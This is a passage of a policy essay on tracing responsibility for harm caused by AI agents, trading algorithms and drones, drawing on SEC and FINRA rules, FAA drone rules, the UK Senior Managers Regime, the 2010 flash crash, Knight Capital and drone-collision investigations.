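With a **public register**, the clinic types the ID into a website and reads the name. The internet's domain name directory worked this way until 2018. For most domains, anyone could look up the name and address the owner had given. Lookups were fast and free, but the details were often false. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, companies that sell domain names hid most of the personal details, and investigators now have to request them.

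**A regulator** can hold the names, as the SEC and the FAA do. The clinic reports the ID to the agency, which can keep the names private and check that the complaint is genuine. But the clinic has to wait until the agency decides to look into the complaint, and a government can easily build a register without hiring enough people to answer questions about it, as the FAA's 25 agents show.

**The provider** that issued the ID keeps the customer's name and discloses it when the law requires. US police can usually get a subscriber's name with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. The clinic can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the provider identify them, but for a loss of $2,000, the lawyer would cost more than the clinic could recover. If the provider is abroad, even police may wait a long time. A US presidential review group estimated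 in 2013 that foreign governments' requests for records held in the United States took about ten months on average.

**The affected party could ask the provider directly.** The clinic would show the provider its logs and get the name without a court order. US law similarly lets a state release a vehicle owner's details to someone preparing a lawsuit, so a person whose parked car was hit can trace the plate. But the story is hard to check, and a stalker can also claim to have been hit.

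| Who looks up the name | Likely speed | Who can see names | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in a public register | Seconds | Everyone | False entries, harassment |
| A regulator | Minutes to weeks, depending on staff | Officials | Small cases wait; one large target for hackers |
| The provider, under legal process | Weeks to months | The provider, then police or a court | Cost, foreign providers, deleted logs |
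| The affected party, through the provider | Hours to days | The provider, then anyone with a convincing complaint | Fraudulent complaints |

The speeds for agents are guesses, since nobody has run any of these systems for agents at scale.

If the clinic only wants the flood to stop, it doesn't need the name, because the provider can suspend the account or pass on a message. If such requests were handled quickly, fewer names would have to be released.

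### When several companies each hold part of the answer

The clinic example assumed that one provider issued the ID and knew the customer. Now suppose a freelance recruiter called Priya set up the agent to collect doctors' contact details. She bought it from a reseller, which runs its agents on another company's platform. The platform sends its web requests through a third company's remote browsers and uses models from two AI developers.

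The clinic's log leads to the browser company, whose customer is the platform. The platform's customer is the reseller, and only the reseller knows who Priya is. The AI developers may have the best evidence of what she asked for, but if the platform pays for all its customers through one account, the developers' records identify only the platform. The clinic also doesn't know which developers to ask.

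If each of the three companies in the chain has a 90% chance of giving a correct answer, the whole lookup works 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. Delays lower that chance further, and they add up because the clinic learns each company's name only from the one before and has to ask them one at a time. If each company takes 20 days to reply and deletes its logs after 30, the reseller gets the request on day 40, when its logs are already gone.

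One remedy is to require the company that outsiders can see, the one sending the request to the clinic's site, to be able to name the person behind it, or at least to get the name within a set time. The SEC places a similar duty on brokers. The browser company would then demand identification from the platform, and the platform from the reseller, before any incident. The burden would fall on every customer, and small companies might stop serving hobbyists.

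Another option is to copy CAT's design. Every provider could give the same customer the same code and keep the name to itself. If Priya ran agents through five platforms, an investigator could see that one customer was behind all of them and ask any of the five who she was. Investigators would not have to follow the long chain, and no central database would hold names. But this design would share CAT's problems. A customer with two identity documents could get two codes, and anyone who linked a code to a person could follow that person everywhere the code appeared. This would reveal a stock trader's trades, but it could reveal most of the private life of someone whose agent books medical appointments and reads the news, so ordinary websites should probably never receive the code.

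### What it costs to publish names

The best evidence on letting the public look up names comes from car registration. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective got her home address from California's motor vehicle records. Opponents of abortion used license plates to trace doctors and patients they had seen at clinics. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994. More recently, people have used public aircraft records to follow celebrities' private jets. Since March 2025, the FAA has let private aircraft owners ask it to hide their names from its public websites.

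Operators of AI agents could face the same treatment. Someone who runs an agent for a women's shelter or a dissident newspaper has good reason not to appear in a public list. So does an engineer who is named as the contact for an unpopular company's agent but may have had little say in what it does. A public list would also make mistakes harder to undo. If a thief uses a stolen key, a regulator that looks up the innocent owner can discover the error privately, but members of the public who find the owner's address may act against the owner before the error is discovered.

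These harms could reduce attribution as well as privacy. In the first numerical example, p1 (registration) was 0.7, p3 (successful lookup) was 0.8, and R was about 0.30. A public register that made every lookup succeed would raise p3 to 1, but if fear of exposure cut registration to 0.5, R would fall to 0.27 and the register would identify fewer people. It would identify more people only if registration stayed above 0.56. No study has measured how much publishing names would discourage people from registering agents, so it is unclear whether registration would stay above that level.

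Who can look up a name should probably depend on whether it belongs to a company or an individual. Companies already appear in public business registers, and one that deploys agents for thousands of customers loses little by having its name and a working complaints address linked to those agents. The clinic could then have reached the browser company on the first morning. An individual's name, such as Priya's, could stay with the reseller until someone had a legal reason to ask for it.

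## What named persons and organization charts add

An investigator who has matched an identifier to a record still has to find out who controlled the system. Some records name only a firm, while others also list officers or supervisors, or include a diagram of the business. How much these details help depends on which people the firm has to name and whether those people had any power over the system.

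### Form 13H, item by item

The cover page of the SEC's *Form 13H* (2011) gives the large trader's name, taxpayer number and addresses, and names an "authorized person". Under the form's instructions, this must be a human being who has permission to file for the firm, and the SEC will contact them if the filing needs explaining. By signing, they vouch for everything in the form, and intentional misstatements are federal crimes. But they need not be involved in trading, and in many firms a compliance officer would be the natural choice.

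The rest of the form has six items. A "trading affiliate" in the table is a company that is under common control with the large trader and makes its own decisions about trading US-listed stocks or options.

| Item | What the large trader reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its types of business, and the business and strategies of each trading affiliate |
| 2 | Other forms that it or its trading affiliates file with the SEC |
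| 3 | Affiliates registered with the US futures regulator, and its main foreign regulators |
| 4 | An organization chart and a list of affiliates |
| 5 | Its legal form, and the names of its partners, executive officers, directors or trustees |
| 6 | The brokers where it or its trading affiliates have accounts |

The strategy descriptions in Item 1 can be very short. The SEC's model answer describes one firm's entire proprietary trading business as "focusing on statistical arbitrage", and a firm could run two hundred programs under that description.

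Item 5 lists the most people. A partnership lists its general partners and any limited partner with more than a 10% financial interest in the accounts. A corporation lists its directors and executive officers (those who make policy), but not its shareholders. The SEC's rule also lets a company file on behalf of its owners, so a founder who owns an entire trading corporation but holds no post there might not appear on the form.

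The SEC originally wanted Item 6 to include every brokerage account number. It dropped the idea after firms objected, including an investment adviser whose clients had more than 400,000 accounts. A list of brokers is enough to show investigators where to send their requests.

A firm normally has 10 days to file after first crossing a threshold. It must file again within 45 days of the end of each year, and promptly after the end of any quarter in which something on the form became inaccurate. If a firm replaces its head of trading on April 2, it can therefore leave the old name on file until early July without breaking any rule. An investigator examining a June incident could start with someone who left before it happened.

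### What the chart shows

The organization chart in Form 13H shows companies rather than who reports to whom. It must include the large trader, any parent company, the trading affiliates and any affiliates registered with the futures regulator. The SEC wanted the chart so it could understand a firm's structure quickly and assign LTIDs sensibly. A firm can submit the chart it already uses if every required company is on it.

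In an SEC example, a holding company owns a broker and an investment adviser. The broker owns 33% of a separate trading firm, and the adviser owns two smaller advisers. Five of these six companies count as large traders, but they don't all have to file. If the broker and the adviser each file, the trading firm's orders carry the broker's LTID. The organization chart shows why, and the two filings also show that the broker and the adviser have the same parent.

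This can save investigators a lot of time. Suppose the two subsidiaries of the invented parent company from earlier now file separately, and they repeatedly trade a thinly traded stock with each other, making it look much busier than it is. The trades alone show two LTIDs, which could belong to unrelated firms with opposite opinions about the stock. The filings show that both firms have the same parent, so the SEC can question that parent on the first day instead of writing to two firms and waiting for one to mention the connection.

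On another morning, Subsidiary B's trend follower sells 350,000 shares in four minutes. A programmer changed the size of its orders the night before, and a colleague approved the change after testing it on old data. A risk manager raised the program's trading limit in March because it kept setting off alarms. The trader on duty sees the selling but has to phone someone else to stop it.

The chart adds nothing here because the SEC has already used the LTID to identify the firm, and the chart doesn't show who wrote the program, who approved it or who could stop it. None of the four people is a director or an executive officer, so Item 5 doesn't name them either. The SEC can require the firm to provide more information about its accounts and trading, but the names are in the firm's software logs and staff schedules.

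### Registering the people who design algorithms

A separate US rule does cover some of these people. FINRA (2016) proposed that brokers register the staff who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying trading algorithms, or for supervising that work day to day. In its filing with the SEC, it cited how widely its members used such algorithms. The SEC approved the rule on April 7, 2016. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016) summarized the reasoning that, because humans build all algorithms, those humans should be qualified and easy to identify if their work causes harm.

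FINRA's registration rule doesn't cover everyone who works on a trading algorithm. Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* gives the example of a head trader who explains a strategy to a lead developer. Both must register, but the programmers under the lead developer don't have to. The National Law Review quotes a FINRA example in which one person designs the strategy, writes the code and controls later changes, and only that person must register.

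In the trend follower case, the programmer would have to register if they were the main person behind the change and worked for a FINRA member. The risk manager and the trader on duty wouldn't have to register under this rule, because it covers supervising design work, not supervising live trading. Hedge funds and software vendors generally aren't FINRA members, so the rule doesn't cover most of their developers either.

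Even for the designers it covers, registration links a person to a firm, not to an algorithm. Designers register as "Securities Traders", the same category as people who trade stocks. If a broker has sixty of them, an investigator gets sixty names with no sign of which three built the program that failed. The European codes for people and algorithms identify the program better. FINRA does keep people's employment histories, which helps when the designer has changed firms. Since registering means passing an exam, the rule probably does more to ensure that designers know securities law than to help anyone find them.

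### The drone's owner and its pilot

eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, part of the US federal rules for small drones, requires the operator of a commercial drone flight to designate a remote pilot in command before or during the flight. This person is "directly responsible for and is the final authority" over the drone's operation. The 2019 text reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 107.19* also requires them to be able to direct the aircraft, so the person responsible for the flight can also control it.

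The weakness is that the rule doesn't require a company to file the designation with the FAA or put it in writing. If one of the roofing company's six drones breaks a skylight, the company will usually know which employee was flying, but if it doesn't want to say, it can claim not to remember.

#### Supervisors under Part 108

The FAA's planned rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would change who is responsible and what records exist. According to Ryan, the FAA missed its first deadline and issued a proposal in August 2025. It sent the final version to the White House on July 10, 2026, where it is still under review. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public. The roles described here come from the proposal and could change in the final rule.

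The proposal largely does away with the pilot. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the FAA reasons that the pilot's role will keep shrinking as drones become more autonomous. Most responsibility would move to the operator, usually a company, which would have to fill two positions:

- an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety and security of the whole operation
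- a flight coordinator, who watches the drones in flight and intervenes if necessary

Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* says the proposed rule would require coordinators only "where needed", so some operations might have just a supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says recreational flights would not need a supervisor.

A record-keeping rule may be the most useful part of the proposal for attribution. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that operators would have to record every flight, including the drone's registration number, its path and the names of the staff assigned to it. If a delivery drone broke the skylight, an investigator could use the broadcast to identify the company, and the company's log to identify the coordinator on duty. The investigator would still have to ask the company for its records, but the company could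 no longer claim to have forgotten who was on duty. The Transportation Security Administration would also vet supervisors and coordinators, which should make it harder to put an invented person in the log.

It is less clear that the people named would have much control. Neither supervisors nor coordinators would need an FAA certificate. Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, objects in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that they need only be "familiar" with airspace and flight restrictions, with no standard for proving it. Duquette would have them train and pass tests as dispatchers do. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups also warned that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of controlling the drone directly.

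A coordinator's workload also limits their control. Suppose one coordinator watches 20 delivery drones, and each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every 10 minutes. The drones then take up all of the coordinator's time. If two drones have a problem at once, one has to wait. The flight log would correctly name the coordinator, who was on duty and had the authority to intervene but may not have had time.

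### Sponsors for AI agents

Companies that use many AI agents have begun to keep directories of them, much as they do for employees. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is one example. Anyone who creates an agent identity in it must name a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. The owner, a separate role, manages the agent's technical settings.

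An outsider can't search such a directory. But once an investigator has reached the company, the directory could show within minutes which employee sponsors the agent. Finding that out might otherwise take weeks. The directory also helps the company, which might not otherwise know that the agent exists until someone complains.

However, sponsors leave. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year and nobody updates the directory, about 28% of its agents will have lost their original sponsor after two years (1 − 0.85²). Microsoft deals with this by transferring the agent to the departing sponsor's manager. That keeps a current name on file, but after a few departures, the listed manager could have inherited ninety agents and never looked at most of them. The manager can find out what an agent does, but probably only after it causes trouble.

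A sponsor also may not be the person who gave the agent its instructions. If a sales employee tells an agent to contact 10,000 customers and it sends each of them forty messages, the directory leads to the sponsor in the IT department. The sponsor can have the agent shut down, which may be the most urgent step. To find the sales employee, the company needs a log of who instructed the agent and when.

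#### A business with one human

One US state is considering going much further. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, reported on November 1 that the business would need only one human. This seems to make attribution easy, because there is only one person to find.

But the value of naming a person depends on what that person has to do. US states already require companies to have a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address who accepts legal papers. Some registered agents serve thousands of companies and have no say in any of them. If the single human has a similar role, a court will know where to send a lawsuit, but that person may not know what the business was doing. An owner would have a financial stake and perhaps the power to close the business. But neither an agent nor an owner would necessarily be monitoring the AI when it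 starts sending out false invoices.

A law could instead require the human to be able to see what the AI is doing and to halt it. That would be a real safeguard, but supervising the AI would be a job in itself, and avoiding that work is presumably much of the appeal of an AI-run business. Someone supervising fifty businesses at once would have the same problem as the flight coordinator with twenty drones.

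### Many hands

The trend follower's four employees are a small example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Writing about governments in 1980, Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in the 1990s. Teams write programs in pieces, reuse other people's code and run it on other companies' machines, and a fault can come from the way the pieces fit together.

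This problem would remain even if investigators had a perfect record of that morning. They would know that the programmer made orders larger, the tester used old data, the risk manager raised the limit and the trader couldn't stop the program alone. They would also know that the old limit would have stopped the program after a few seconds, and that the firm would never have released the change if the tester had used recent data. Each of the four could still truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without somebody else's mistake.

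A rule that requires a firm to name one responsible person determines only who must answer the regulator's questions. That can be a reasonable compromise, since without it a firm can send investigators from one department to the next for months. But it risks leading everyone else to assume that the named person caused whatever went wrong.

#### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls one version of this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's 2019 paper examines the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although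 confusing instruments and automation had shaped what they did.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to US crash investigators, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

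Vasquez, who could have braked, bore some of the blame. Investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But they also faulted Uber for failing to guard against the predictable tendency of people to stop paying attention after watching a machine work well for hours. Identifying the driver was easy and didn't require a register. If the inquiry had stopped there, nobody would have examined the decisions about the software and the brakes.

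#### Authority to stop the system

The usual reply is that nobody should be named as responsible for an automated system unless they have the power to stop it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems. Once its rules for these systems apply, organizations that use one must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must let those people interrupt it.

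| Record | Who it names | What it ties them to | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13H | Authorized person, officers, directors, partners | The firm | Officers probably can, but perhaps not quickly |
| FINRA registration | Main designers and their supervisors | The firm | Not necessarily |
| Part 107 designation | Remote pilot in command | One flight, with no filing | Yes |
| Part 108 log, as proposed | Assigned operations staff | One flight | Coordinators can intervene |
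| Company agent directory | Sponsor | One agent | Depends on the company |

A person needs more than formal authority to stop a system. The trader who watched the trend follower sell could be given a stop button, but would still hesitate if pressing it by mistake cost the firm $200,000 and the trader their bonus. The person also needs to know what normal behavior looks like and have enough time to react. When an agent can do its damage in two seconds, only an automatic limit will stop it, and the person to look for is whoever set that limit.

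The person who can stop a system in the moment, often a junior employee on shift, is also rarely the person who approved the software and its testing budget and so could have made it safer. Investigators want to identify both, so it would make sense to record both names for an automated trading program or a fleet of agents.

One argument for naming people even when their control is imperfect is that it changes the firm's behavior beforehand, which matters more than the information it gives the regulator. A manager who knows they will have to answer for a system has a reason to ask for better alarms, a stop button and written approvals before accepting the job. An investigator would later want those approvals too. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the named person is senior enough to refuse, and a shift worker who asks for a stop button may simply be replaced.

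### Responsibility maps in British banks

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the closest thing to a large test of this idea. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016, and the government extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

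Each senior manager has a statement listing the parts of the business they answer for. Banks and some other large firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how they have divided those duties and who reports to whom. This map is much closer to the usual organization chart than the Form 13H chart is. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

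Under another part of the regime, firms must certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms, or who check that their use stays within the rules, are fit for the job. In Britain, the colleague who approved the trend follower's new order size might therefore have had to be certified. This still doesn't give a regulator a list of who approved each program, but it covers an important role that both Form 13H and the FINRA rule leave out.

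#### What the evaluations measured

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published an evaluation of the regime in December 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews. About 95% of the firms that answered its survey said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior, even though they have to pay for the rules.

But the survey measured perceived change. The firms knew their own regulator was asking, and few would want to tell it that naming senior managers hadn't changed how they behaved. The survey also had no comparison group, and banks were going through many other reforms at the same time. It didn't test whether regulators found the responsible person more often or faster than before.

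Enforcement has been rare. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, opened 34 investigations into senior managers in roughly the first five years and imposed one fine, according to figures the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request. Managers may have become more careful, or regulators may have found it difficult to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. How often regulators punish people is therefore a poor guide both to deterrence and to how often they can work out who was responsible.

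Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, paid a fine of about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to unmask the author of an anonymous letter. He had done this personally, so no map of responsibilities was needed to connect him to it.

The second case is closer to automated systems. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company, which in turn relied on many subcontractors. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the outsourcing adequately. Regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

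In this many-hands problem, a regulator did reach a named person with real authority over the project. The formal assignment of duties probably made the case easier to bring, because Abarca couldn't argue that overseeing the supplier was someone else's job. It is less likely to have helped the PRA find Abarca, since a bank's chief information officer is an obvious person to ask about a failed computer project. Nor did the regime produce a quick result, as the fine came five years after the failure.

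A better test is possible because the regime reached different kinds of firms in different years. Between 2016 and 2018, banks had to name responsible managers under the new rules but insurers did not. Researchers could compare how often regulators identified a responsible individual after similar failures at the two kinds of firms in that period, and how many months it took. No published evaluation appears to have done this.

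## How market and drone incidents were traced

There is no large comparison to rely on, so the next best evidence comes from individual investigations. Two market disruptions and three drone incidents are documented well enough to follow from the first trace to a named person, or to the point where the police gave up.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Investigators had plenty of data but had difficulty working out whose trading had mattered. More than 17 million trades took place between 2 and 3 p.m., and the SEC's staff estimated that they needed five to ten terabytes of records.

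After the crash of May 6, 2010, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, examined trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). It looked closely at the ten accounts with the largest bets on a rise and the ten with the largest bets on a fall. Most had both bought and sold, but one had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51 p.m., and accounted for about 9% of the volume in that time. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described this trader 12 days after the crash, citing testimony that the CFTC's chairman had given Congress on May 11.

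The SEC (2010) and the CFTC released their full report on October 1. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quotes the report's statement that a mutual fund group had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. The program's own selling increased the volume, which made it sell faster.

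Neither report named the seller, because US law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose information about individual traders. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and that it hadn't meant to disrupt the market.

#### A register on one side of the market

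The futures market already had a register of large traders. According to the CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Program*, the agency collects positions from exchanges, brokers and traders, and uses confidential reporting numbers to protect privacy. Brokers identify each account that reaches a reportable size, which was 1,000 contracts for the E-mini, and the CFTC can then require the trader to file a more detailed form. The CFTC can also order any trader above that size to explain its trading, and it sent such orders to more than 40 traders after the crash.

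The stock market had nothing similar. Congress had authorized a register in 1990, after the SEC struggled to analyze the market falls of 1987 and 1989. The SEC proposed one in 1991 and again in 1994 but adopted neither version. In 2010 its staff therefore had to combine records from dozens of sources and line up their time stamps. A request to one of the New York Stock Exchange's systems could take ten days. Most orders are never filled, and no single record covered those orders across the stock markets.

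Of these cases, this one comes closest to comparing a market that had a register with one that didn't. The market with a register produced an answer sooner, but the two markets also differed in other ways. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which keeps a record of every order, while stocks were trading on dozens of venues. The agencies also didn't explain exactly how they identified the seller. The CFTC's register probably helped connect accounts to traders, and it gave the agency a way to question them. Even so, CFTC staff listed faster account identification among the improvements they wanted.

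#### The arrest of Navinder Sarao

On April 21, 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his family's west London house. According to Fortune (2015), his case was the first in which US regulators alleged that market manipulation played a role in the crash.

Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which is called spoofing. Such orders can push a price down because other traders see them and expect a fall. According to a Bloomberg article in the Gulf Times, Sarao's orders on the day of the crash were worth about $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time. His program replaced or modified them 19,000 times before he canceled them, and none were filled. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

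US authorities took almost five years to connect Sarao publicly with the crash, but an investigator could have learned his name immediately by asking CME who was placing and canceling large numbers of orders. CME had noticed him doing this in 2009 and had warned him about it. WGBH's *Who Or What Crashed The Market In A Flash In 2010* (2015) reports that he received a letter of complaint from the exchange on the day of the crash.

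The official investigators seem not to have asked about Sarao's orders because they were looking at other data. Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist who co-wrote the 2010 report, told Bloomberg that the futures analysis relied mainly on completed trades, which left out the orders Sarao canceled. Eric Hunsader, who runs a market data company, told WGBH that his firm had noticed the pattern in the summer of 2010. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman in 2015, attributed the delay to the number of factors behind the crash and the time it takes to build such cases.

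The case began with a whistleblower. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented him, says he spent hundreds of hours analyzing data before he went to the CFTC. Even with his analysis, investigators had spent more than a year tracing Sarao by the time the police arrived, according to City A.M.'s *A Machiavellian mastermind or a naïve kid*.

The CFTC's register was a poor tool for finding someone like Sarao. A position was reportable only if the trader still held it when the market closed. A trader who canceled his orders and ended the day holding nothing could influence prices for hours without reaching the 1,000-contract reporting level. In 2013 the CFTC extended its reporting rules to accounts that trade 50 or more contracts in a day, regardless of what they hold at the close. The change covers more day traders but would have added little in Sarao's case because CME already knew who he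 was.

#### Whether an LTID would have helped

The orders that later drew the most attention were for futures, which the SEC's large trader rule doesn't cover. Waddell & Reed may well have traded enough stock to need an LTID, but it wouldn't have appeared on the firm's E-mini trades. Sarao wouldn't have needed one for his futures trading. Even if he had spoofed the stock market instead, his spoof orders wouldn't have carried an LTID, because brokers attach LTIDs to completed trades and those orders were never completed.

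LTIDs would have helped more in the other half of the investigation, in which SEC staff had to work out who was trading individual stocks, some of which fell to a penny a share. Staff could have sorted the selling by firm much earlier, but they would still have had to find out why those firms were selling.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital mistakenly sent more than 4 million orders into the US stock market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. These led to trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

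Knight was easy to identify. A broker sends orders to an exchange under its own member code, so the exchanges could see which firm the orders came from as they arrived. Knight acknowledged a technology problem the same day.

Large traders had been filing Form 13H for eight months by then, but brokers weren't yet recording LTIDs. The SEC had postponed that requirement from April 30, the date in the rule, to November 30 at the earliest. An LTID would have added nothing because the member code already identified the firm.

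It took longer to find out what had gone wrong inside Knight. The SEC's order against the firm, published in October 2013, reconstructs the failure step by step:

1. Knight wrote new code to handle certain retail orders. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers that needed it.
2. On the eighth server, the signal meant for the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function could no longer tell when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more.
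3. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
4. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.
5. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old function then started on those servers too.

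The SEC's order against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty, doesn't name the technician or charge any individual. Investigators couldn't have identified the technician from Form 13H either, because it doesn't list anyone that junior. The detail in the SEC's account had to come from evidence inside the firm, such as its code, emails and procedures.

The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule. The SEC found Knight's 2012 certificate defective because Knight certified only that it had processes in place to comply. It treated this as another violation by the firm, even though a named person had vouched for the controls in writing. The duty to certify may have made Knight's executives more careful, but it didn't lead them to require a second check on new code.

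### Looking for LTIDs in later cases

Neither case tests the LTID, since it didn't exist in 2010 and wasn't needed in 2012. Later investigations would be a better test, but outsiders can't easily tell what part LTIDs played in them. SEC enforcement orders typically describe what a trader did and which rules it broke, and don't need to include how staff first matched the trades to a name. Form 13H is also confidential, so an LTID could speed up an investigation without appearing in any public document.

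When the SEC adopted the rule, it expected LTIDs to remain a "key tool" even after the Consolidated Audit Trail was running. The SEC could easily check that forecast against its own records and publish how many inquiries each year began with an LTID, and how long staff took to identify the trader in those inquiries compared with others.

### The Staten Island helicopter

At about 7:20 p.m. on September 21, 2017, a small drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the water near Staten Island, New York. It dented a rotor blade, but the helicopter landed safely. Most of the drone was never found, but one motor and part of an arm had stuck in the helicopter.

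The drone's motor helped the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, find the owner. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the motor carried a manufacturing serial number that the manufacturer, DJI, could match to its sales records, and the owner had bought the drone directly from DJI. According to a press release published by sUAS News, *NTSB Investigating Collision Between Drone, U.S. Army Helicopter* (2017), the agency learned of the collision on September 22, identified the operator in the following days and had interviewed him by October 5.

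The pilot had stood in Brooklyn and flown the drone about 2.5 miles away, far out of sight. When the signal dropped, he waited about half an hour and assumed that the drone had fallen into the sea. He didn't know about the collision until the NTSB contacted him. He gave investigators the flight logs from his tablet, and the last recorded position matched the helicopter's. The sales records had led only to a buyer, so investigators relied on these logs and the interview to establish that the buyer was also the pilot.

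Registration played no reported part in tracing the pilot. The collision happened during the months in 2017 when hobbyists didn't have to register, after the decision in *Taylor v. Huerta*. The pilot had registered earlier, while the rule was in force, but the NTSB lists the drone as unregistered. Even a current registration might not have helped, because a hobbyist's entry in the FAA's register didn't list individual drones at the time, and the registration number was supposed to be on the drone's body, most of which was lost.

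The pilot may have lost the hobbyist's exemption by flying the drone out of sight. The 2012 law that protected model aircraft defined them as aircraft flown within sight of the operator, and the NTSB's report classes the flight under Part 107, the rules for other small drones. A duty that begins when a pilot breaks another rule is useful to a prosecutor, but it doesn't put the pilot's name on file beforehand.

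### The Los Angeles firefighting aircraft

On January 9, 2025, a drone hit a "Super Scooper", a plane that was dropping water on the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) reports that the plane was grounded for at least three days and that the drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro.

FBI agents and Los Angeles police searched neighborhoods for surveillance footage that might help identify the operator, according to DroneDJ's *Ben Affleck questioned as FBI hunts for rogue drone pilot*. Investigators also had a piece of the drone, which had lodged in the plane's wing. Twenty-two days after the collision, on January 31, prosecutors charged Peter Akemann. He had launched the drone from the top of a parking garage in Santa Monica and lost sight of it after flying it more than 1.5 miles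 toward the fire. That September, he was sentenced to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention and ordered to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper* (2025).

LAist's *Drone operator to plead guilty in crash that damaged water-dropping plane* reports that the acting US attorney said officials had traced the drone to Akemann from the piece in the wing, but wouldn't say how. They could have matched a serial number to DJI's records, as in the Staten Island case, or to the FAA's register. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* credits the FAA with "substantial assistance", which might mean a registration lookup but might just as well mean help with flight restrictions or radar. Akemann later wrote to the court that news reports had made him worry the drone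 was his, but it is unclear from reports of the letter whether he contacted anyone.

Registration and Remote ID were both in force by then, but they may not have covered this drone. A Mini 3 Pro with its standard battery is just light enough to be exempt from registration for recreational use. A larger battery puts it over the limit, and the public accounts don't say which one Akemann used. GAO notes that the exemption applies only to drones flown entirely within the rules for recreational flights. Akemann flew out of sight and into restricted airspace, so he may have needed to register the drone whatever it weighed.

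The FAA's lookup tool now works for wreckage as well as live signals. According to the FAA, authorized officers can search by a serial number read from the manufacturer's markings. The search returns a name only if the owner registered that drone, whereas the manufacturer has a sales record for any customer who bought directly from it, even one who never registered.

### Gatwick Airport

In Britain's best-known drone incident, investigators had nothing they could look up to trace whoever was responsible. On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported a drone near the runway. Repeated sightings kept the runway closed for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines canceled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers.

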